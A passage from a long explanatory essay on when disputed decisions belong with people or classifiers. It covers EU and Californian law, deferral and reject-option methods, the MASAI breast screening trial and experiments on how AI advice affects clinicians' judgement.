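Defenders of automation also say that human decision-makers escape scrutiny. Few employers check whether their managers reject similar applicants at different rates, and a manager's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. This seems right, and it is a drawback of keeping decisions with people. An organisation can reduce the problem by sending a sample of cases to two reviewers, without telling either reviewer, and publishing how often they differ. Auditing an algorithm or human reviewers can reveal who loses from the current standard, but it cannot establish which standard is correct.

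A human reviewer may also approve whatever the software suggests, as people under time pressure often do. The organisation then pays for a reviewer who can be blamed for the decisions, but the classifier still makes them. Preventing this depends on how the work is arranged, so arguments about who should decide cannot resolve it. If an organisation cannot arrange the work so that reviewers actually overrule the software, it has lost its main reason for employing them.

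The strongest objection to this argument is volume. Gordon and colleagues noted in 2022 that Facebook made the vast majority of its moderation decisions with classifiers, and that YouTube worked similarly. If a platform had 10 million doubtful posts a day, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each for eight hours would get through 960. The platform would need more than 10,000 reviewers on duty every day, and 30 seconds is too short to give anyone a considered reason. If only 5% of those posts would divide careful reviewers, about 520 people could handle them, provided the platform could identify those posts. A platform that can't manage even that must realistically choose between deciding automatically and leaving every doubtful post up, which is also a decision that affects people. In that case, the argument supports little more than allowing an appeal to a person afterwards.

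### When the argument is strong and when it is weak

The argument is stronger when more is at stake, because the choice of standard matters only as much as its effects do. It is also stronger when decisions are hard to reverse. Tests against the same labels will not reveal a bad standard in advance, so the organisation will have to learn about it from complaints, which help only if it can still undo the harm. High volume makes human review expensive, but it also means that a questionable standard affects more people.

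A right to appeal changes few decisions if few people use it. Suppose an automated system refuses 1,000 disputed applications, and a careful reviewer would reverse 300 of those refusals. If 5% of the applicants appeal, and their cases are typical, the reviewer will see 50 cases and reverse 15. The other 285 refusals that the reviewer would have reversed will stand, even though every applicant had the right to appeal. People who are ill, busy or unaware that the refusal rested on a disputed judgement are probably among the least likely to appeal.

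| Disputed decision | Stakes | Can it be undone? | Volume | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery after a borderline biopsy | High | No | Low | Useful only before the operation |
| Refusal to pay for a treatment | Often high | Partly, but delay can do harm | High | Possible, but hard for sick people |
| Removal of a comment | Usually low | Mostly | Very high | Cheap to offer |

A person should classify the biopsy before anyone acts on the result. Automatically removing the comment is defensible if a person reviews appeals quickly, except when the post is about an election tomorrow, because restoring it next week would be useless. The insurer can automate approvals, which nobody will want to dispute, and send every proposed refusal to a doctor. This costs the insurer some money in wrongly approved claims, but it puts the risk of a bad standard on the party that chose it.

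### What the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

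In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even where a person could have made the decision instead.

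Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require a person to decide each case. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

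California has gone further in health insurance. Since January 2025, a state law, SB 1120, has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that judgement, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban applies only to decisions that go against the patient, which leaves insurers room to automate approvals. It covers all of those decisions, even the ones on which any two doctors would agree.

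## Choosing which cases go to an expert

Under the Californian law, the software's answer determines which claims a person has to decide. An organisation can also use deferral, which sorts cases by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, lets it decide the easy ones and passes the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation at Facebook, where a program filtered out the obvious violations and human moderators screened what remained. When experts disagree, deferral reduces errors only if the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

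### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferral comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). For each case, it compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a review:

defer if (1 − probability of the most likely label) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a wrong label costs 100 and a pathologist's review costs 20. The rule then defers every slide on which the classifier's chance of error is above 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. If the classifier's chance of being right is known to be above 80%, it can label the slide, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of review vary between cases, which would suit a hospital where some slides need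 a scarce specialist.

A classifier can be unsure because a case is ambiguous or because it is novel, a distinction Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) draw in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that an ambiguous case lies in a region where the label is unclear, while a novel case lies where the classifier had little or no training data. A pathologist may find a novel slide easy, such as one showing a rare but distinctive tumour missing from the training set, but may well be as unsure as the classifier about an ambiguous slide.

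### What a review is worth on a disputed case

Suppose a slide has 60% support for atypia. To define "error", suppose also that the hospital accepts the verdict of a full panel after discussion, and that panels settle on atypia for 60% of slides like this one. If the classifier answers "atypia", it will be wrong 40% of the time, at an average cost of 40 per slide. A review costs only 20, so under Chow's rule the classifier defers.

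But the rule counts only the price of the review, as if the reviewer never made mistakes. The table adds the reviewer's errors:

| Who decides | Chance of error | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Expert who is never wrong | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert who matches the panel 60% of the time | 40% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Expert who orders a further stain for 10 and is then right 95% of the time | 5% | 5 | 30 | 35 |

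Sending the slide to one ordinary expert costs 60 instead of 40 and prevents no errors on average. At these costs, review would lower the total cost only if the expert matched the panel more than 80% of the time. An expert with extra information might do so, as the example of the further stain shows.

Asking several experts can also help, but a simple vote may not. If three pathologists each match the panel 60% of the time and err independently, their majority matches it only about 65% of the time. The hospital would pay 60 for the reviews and still lose an average of 35 to errors. Asking all three is worthwhile only if they confer and errors are expensive enough to justify their time. If an error cost 1,000, the classifier would cost 400 on average for this slide, while a conference that matched the panel 80% of the time would cost 260, including the pathologists' time.

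A hospital may still refer the slide because it wants an accountable person to decide. It then pays an extra 20 for an explanation and the chance of correction, but shouldn't expect a more accurate first answer.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built the expert's errors into the training of the classifier. They give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, the model should hand over cases it is fairly sure about if the doctor is surer still. Their method, learning to defer, therefore minimises the errors of the whole system:

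total loss = classifier's loss on the cases it keeps + expert's loss on the cases it defers

Madras and colleagues proved that the older kind of rule is a special case of theirs, in which the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who is never wrong. Real experts' loss varies from case to case. The researchers add that a model should defer less often on cases from a group that the human decision-maker is biased against.

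Mozannar and Sontag found a practical way to train such a system. If expert reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. To train the classifier to follow this rule, they add a "defer" output alongside the ordinary labels. Each training example needs the case, the correct label and the expert's answer. Training always raises the output for the correct label, and raises "defer" as well only if the expert was right.

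Suppose 60% of a certain kind of slide are atypia and 40% are benign, and the expert classifies 70% of them correctly. The classifier's three outputs settle in the proportions 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.7, or about 35% atypia, 24% benign and 41% defer, so it defers. If the expert were right only half the time, the classifier would answer "atypia" itself. Developers can account for the price of a review by adding it to the expert's cost.

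Training the two parts together also lets the classifier specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's illustrations, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple classifier that has to handle both groups does badly on each, but one trained to work with the expert leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one.

Much of the early evidence came from simulated experts because data on real decisions are hard to get. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), however, found gains in diagnosing diabetic eye disease from estimating how likely the algorithm and the doctors were to be wrong on each case.

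These methods are a weaker safeguard when the labels are in dispute. The program needs correct labels to learn when the expert is right, and the label on a borderline slide is usually a panel's verdict. A single expert matches the panel no more often than the classifier does on these slides, and a review costs money, so the program will classify the slide itself. This is the right choice given the hospital's costs, but it automates exactly the cases on which careful experts disagree. A hospital that wants a person to decide those cases has to add a separate rule for them.

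### Giving the expert a short list

A classifier can also narrow the choice without making it. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of labels that includes the correct one at a rate chosen in advance. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, explain the procedure, which for a 90% rate goes roughly like this:

1. Take perhaps 1,000 slides with known labels that the classifier did not train on.
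2. For each slide, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the correct label looked unlikely.
3. Find the score that 90% of the slides do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new slide, list every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new slide 55% atypia, 30% benign, 13% DCIS and 2% invasive cancer, the list is "atypia or benign". If it gives 97% to invasive cancer, the list has one label and the classifier can label the slide without an expert. The 90% holds only if the new slides come from the same source as the 1,000. It holds even for a poor classifier, but the lists will be longer.

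The guarantee is an average over all slides. Suppose four-fifths of slides are clear and the rest are borderline. If the lists include the correct label for 95% of the clear slides but only 70% of the borderline ones, the overall rate is still 90%.

The expert may have to choose from the list or be free to go outside it. Bary and colleagues cite experiments in which experts were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. But experts held to the list cannot give the correct label when the list omits it.

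"Atypia or benign" describes a disputed slide more accurately than either label alone. But if the 1,000 known labels are majority votes, the procedure's guarantee covers only the majority's choice, and the list may omit the minority's label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research on skin conditions in which lists built from voted labels fell up to 10% short of their guaranteed coverage when measured against the full spread of experts' answers.

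### Predicting where experts will disagree

A hospital could instead send cases for a second opinion if doctors seem likely to disagree about them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018). Doctors had graded each photograph for diabetic eye disease from 1 to 5, and a patient graded 3 or above needs to see a specialist quickly. On more than 20% of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade of 3 or above and others gave a lower grade.

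The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ. For a three-to-two split this is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.48. They then trained a model to predict from the photograph alone whether disagreement would be high or low. It reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen high-disagreement image above a randomly chosen low-disagreement one 78% of the time.

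This direct method did better than training a classifier on the grades and measuring how widely it spread its probabilities, which gave an AUC of 0.73, or 0.77 after improvements. The doctors knew things about the patients that the photographs did not show. Suppose two groups of patients have similar photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to choose grade 1 for one group and grade 3 for the other. A classifier that sees only the photographs will split its probability evenly between the two grades, which looks like severe disagreement, although the doctors agree about every patient. A model trained on the disagreement itself can learn that doctors agree about patients with photographs like these.

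Raghu and colleagues also tested whether their model could find cases in which a more careful diagnosis would differ from the usual one. For a smaller set of photographs, they had individual grades, typically more than ten per image, and a consensus that three doctors had reached by discussion. The model identified, with an AUC of 0.81, the images whose majority grade differed from the consensus. It also ranked images by how far individual grades were from the consensus, about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. This is encouraging for deferral, because these are cases in which a closer look changed the diagnosis.

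Disagreement is much harder to predict among the physicians who graded AI answers in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUC of only 0.58 using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. One feature was the number of graders, which may explain some of even that small success, since more graders have more chances to disagree. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.485, no better than guessing. They suggest that disagreement is easier to predict from images graded on a standard scale than from open-ended text. They tried only fairly simple models on the text summaries, so a language model trained to predict disagreement might do better.

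Suppose a fifth of a clinic's cases are disputed, and it can afford second opinions for a fifth of all cases. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for disputed and undisputed cases, a model with an AUC of 0.78 would catch about half of the disputed cases. A model with an AUC of 0.58 would catch about 27%, and choosing at random would catch 20%. If the clinic has only the weaker model, it might as well have two people read a random sample.

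### Overconfidence learned from voted labels

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the classifier's probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. Classifiers tend to be overconfident on disputed cases because most of them learn from majority votes. If a classifier is 95% sure of atypia on the 60% slide, the expected cost of an error is calculated as 5 instead of 40, and Chow's rule never sends the slide to an expert.

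Developers commonly use temperature scaling to correct a classifier's overconfidence after training. They divide the classifier's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If the raw score for atypia is 2 points higher than the score for benign, the classifier's confidence in atypia is 88%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%, while 0.62 raises it to 96%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled cases.

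Tao and colleagues show that this correction can make calibration worse when the labels are majority votes. They built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of cases and an ambiguous group between them, in which annotators would choose one label 70% of the time and another 30%. The majority label in the ambiguous group was always the same, so a classifier that predicted it always matched the vote, and near certainty seemed justified. Temperature scaling produced a temperature of 0.62, which raised the classifier's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the labels that individual annotators would give.

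Fitting the correction to individual annotators' labels reduces the gap without retraining the classifier. Across four image and text datasets, the best version reduced it by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did as well with one randomly chosen annotator's label per case as with the full spread of labels. If annotators split 70–30 on many cases, single labels drawn at random will also split about 70–30, whereas majority votes will split 100–0. When only the majority votes were available, a method that softens them using the classifier's own confidence reduced the gap by 9% to 77%.

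The two medical datasets didn't record real disagreement, so the researchers simulated it from a model of how dermatologists confuse skin conditions. The improvement on real medical disputes could therefore be smaller. Correct calibration also doesn't make the expert better. It gets the 60% slide past Chow's threshold, and the hospital then has to ask whether a review would help.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

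Breast screening provides the best evidence on routing in practice. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the routing rule. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

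*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents both analyses together.

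| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

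The trial mainly tested whether AI support would cause screening to miss more cancers. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything below 1.20, so the trial succeeded. It did not show that interval cancers became rarer, because the confidence interval includes 1.

The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit, because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sánchez points out that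 the trial's analyses measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor the detection of harmless cancers.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no diagnosis was automated. The software selected mammograms for a second reading by the risk of cancer, not by the likelihood that radiologists would disagree. A second reader can add a lot here, since the first may have overlooked something and a biopsy can later show which reader was right. The trial can't separate the effect of this routing from that of the software's marks on the images.

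How well the routing works depends on the software. The retrospective study that gives the routing rule found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of these would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule.

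Routing can also send cases to a consensus meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This outperformed conventional reading.

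### Why two good judges can do worse than one

A hospital that combines a good pathologist with a good classifier can end up less accurate than either one alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their theorem covers two or more judges who are perfectly calibrated, so that when a judge says 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or no will be less accurate than every one of them in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

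A small example with 150 slides shows how this happens:

| Slides | Pathologist's probability of atypia | Classifier's probability of atypia | Slides that really are atypia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of atypia to 100 slides, of which 90 have it, and a 20% probability to the other 50, of which 10 have it. Each classifies 130 of the 150 slides correctly. If the hospital follows whichever judge is more confident, it classifies only 120 correctly. The judges disagree on 20 slides, and on all of them the more confident judge gives 90% and is wrong. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% on those slides, which leads to the same 20 mistakes.

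A judge's 90% confidence is reliable over all slides but may be uninformative on the slides where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues' theorem leaves one exception, for a calibrated judge who is completely certain, because the other judge's disagreement can't make that judge any less likely to be right. One judge could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, as in automated line calling in tennis.

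The hospital could do better with a record of both judges' answers and the correct labels. The judges' answers alone would not be enough, but with the correct labels the hospital would see that disputed slides are always benign in this example, and could get 140 right. Learning to defer uses records like this. An experiment with radiologists, described in the next section, also supports dividing cases between people and AI.

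### When the AI makes the same mistakes

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person must know about an AI system to be sure of benefiting from its predictions. If the person knows exactly how the predictions relate to the truth, almost any new information from the AI helps. Usually the person knows this only roughly, and then the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's matters. If the errors are negatively correlated, the AI tends to guess too high where the person guesses too low. In that case, a cautious way of combining the two always improves on the person alone, as long as the AI's predictions have some known connection to the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the shared error.

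The researchers compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. On questions from ForecastBench, the errors had a correlation of 0.96, so people and the model were wrong in almost the same way. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the ForecastBench questions and to −0.34 on the experiments. No other prompt produced a negative correlation on either set of questions. Even with this prompt, the combined forecast's squared error on the experiments was only about 6% lower than that of people's forecasts after statistical correction.

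*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a person who perfectly combines the AI's prediction with what they already know. Seeing the prediction never leaves such a person worse off, but it helps less the more it overlaps with their own knowledge and the more expert they are.

A classifier trained on experts' labels is likely to have this problem, because it learned from the same people it is supposed to complement. When it repeats a mistake they share, their agreement with it will look like confirmation. A classifier trained on which patients later developed cancer is more likely to make its mistakes on different slides from the experts.

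### Choosing among several experts

Most hospitals have several experts with different strengths, so newer methods choose whom to ask as well as when. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the usual approach, which assigns each expert a separate penalty on each case. The penalty reflects how likely that expert is to be wrong and perhaps what their time costs.

Bary and colleagues use prediction sets for this. If the list for a slide is "atypia or benign", their method looks up how well each pathologist has told those two apart in the past and sends the slide to the best one, who may be mediocre overall. In tests on everyday photographs, such as cats and aeroplanes, the method was right more than 99% of the time, better than the classifier or the best single person. It also spread the work, so that each person it consulted got up to 11 times fewer questions than when it always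 chose the most accurate people. But nearly everyone agrees about what those photographs show, so we can infer little from these results about borderline biopsies.

A new pathologist has no long track record. The method in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) estimates an expert's accuracy on each label from a handful of cases, starting from the assumption that every level of accuracy is equally likely. If a newcomer gets 7 out of 8 atypia slides right, the estimate is (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 80%. The method also tracks the estimate's uncertainty. On images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours, it performed up to 28% better than earlier methods with experts who were not included in its training.

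Other methods don't have to choose a single decision-maker for each case. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can decide alone, hand the case to a particular expert, or combine its prediction with that expert's, while keeping the share of cases it decides alone near a target. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops methods that consult several of the most suitable experts on one case, which would be more useful for a disputed slide.

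Choosing the "best" expert also requires a standard. If the hospital scores its pathologists against a panel's majority, the system will send borderline slides to those who agree with the majority and stop sending them to those who don't. The hospital would then see little disagreement, even though its pathologists still disagreed as much as before. Sending some borderline slides to two pathologists who usually differ would cost more, but it would keep the disagreement visible and give them a reason to confer.

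## What AI advice does to expert judgement

A hospital can have a pathologist decide every slide with the classifier's label on the screen, instead of dividing cases between experts and the classifier. A person then makes each decision and can give reasons for it, which makes this look like the safest arrangement for disputed cases. The pathologist can still leave the decision to the classifier by adopting whatever label is on the screen, or gain nothing from the software by ignoring it. Experiments have found both problems, sometimes in the same people.

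### A radiology experiment with 227 professionals

The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of each possible finding. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

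Most of the radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition. Two smaller groups, totalling 68 radiologists, read the same patients' X-rays both with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the advice changed each radiologist's view of an X-ray.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each finding and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. By this standard the AI, an image classifier published in 2019, did better than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have reached 0.88.

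The radiologists did not get close to that. When they could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own towards them, and the average gap shrank by 18.3%. But their average error did not change significantly, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history helped modestly, cutting the average error by 4.0%, or about one percentage point of probability.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI advice improved readings when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but led to worse readings from those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a finding out.

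### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists used the AI's evidence. They found that radiologists gave it too little weight compared with their own evidence and treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain lung condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. She multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, a probability of 50%. The AI analyses the same X-ray, detects only that shadow, and also reports 50%.

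She has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. But if she treats the AI as independent evidence, she reasons that it has raised the probability from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by another factor of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, and she is now 80% sure because she has counted the same shadow twice.

The mistake can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI reports 30%. That is above the 20% base rate, so she takes it as evidence for the condition and raises her estimate from 50% to 63%. But if the AI usually reports a much higher figure when a shadow like this one is the condition, 30% is evidence against the condition, and she should have lowered her estimate below 50%.

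The researchers fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log of the factor implied by the AI

If the AI's evidence were independent, both weights should be 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of that weight, which reduces the double-counting but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, a radiologist with these weights would go from 50% to 59% when the AI reports 50%, and to 53% when it reports 30%. Similarly, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their own on average, whereas someone who combined the evidence correctly would have lowered it.

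For the two groups who read each patient both ways, the researchers also worked out what would happen to each reading if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
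| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, because a quarter of the readings improved a good deal and the rest got slightly worse.

The radiologists lowered their probability of a finding when the AI confidently ruled it out. This does not fit the explanation that they were simply protecting themselves by raising their probability whenever the AI's was higher and never lowering it.

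Given these habits, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. For cloudy patches in the lung, one of the two main findings, the best policy used a radiologist for about half the cases even when a missed finding was assumed to be extremely harmful, and in most of those cases the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction. This conclusion assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence properly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

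The results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel's average was clearly different from 50%, so an unreliable answer key does not explain them. The experiment provides little evidence about how AI advice affects cases that divide a panel evenly, because agreement with the average means less in those cases. The radiologists received no feedback on their mistakes, and 48% of them did improve with AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help the others and whether the findings apply to generative AI.

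### Following bad advice

Other experiments have found experts trusting AI too much. The standard method is to plant errors in the advice and count how many people follow them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked clinicians why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure, with pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as the possible causes. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, the 457 clinicians first judged two cases alone, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

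The biased model misled clinicians even when they were given explanations, in the form of images highlighting what the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images clearly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who looked closely could have seen that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia.

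Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from flawed advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI.

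Only half the cases had errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap, perhaps 23 points or more. But some of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group did not get, rather than harm from the bad advice. How much is unknown, because the trial had no group that worked without AI.

The largest effects come from a mammogram study that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

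| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real product, and an AI that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic. Still, the very experienced readers were right on fewer than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, so experience only partly protected them.

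Diagnosing autism depends more on judgement than reading a scan does, and AI advice seems to affect both similarly. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident when they used the software, whether or not its suggestion was right.

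### What the pooled studies show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In these experiments, letting the stronger of the two work alone would therefore have given better results on average.

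The loss was concentrated in tasks where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in hospitals and courts (g = −0.27). For writing and other creative work, the estimate was positive but uncertain. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Who was better alone mattered most. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study illustrate this:

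| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and the people came from the same pool. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

Later evidence has not changed this finding much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss in the 2024 review disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only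 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on far less evidence than the first.

For this second review, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The researchers found better results in studies where people and AI did separate parts of the task. Unlike in 2024, they also found larger gains over people alone in studies that gave explanations. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because these studies may have differed from the others in other ways.

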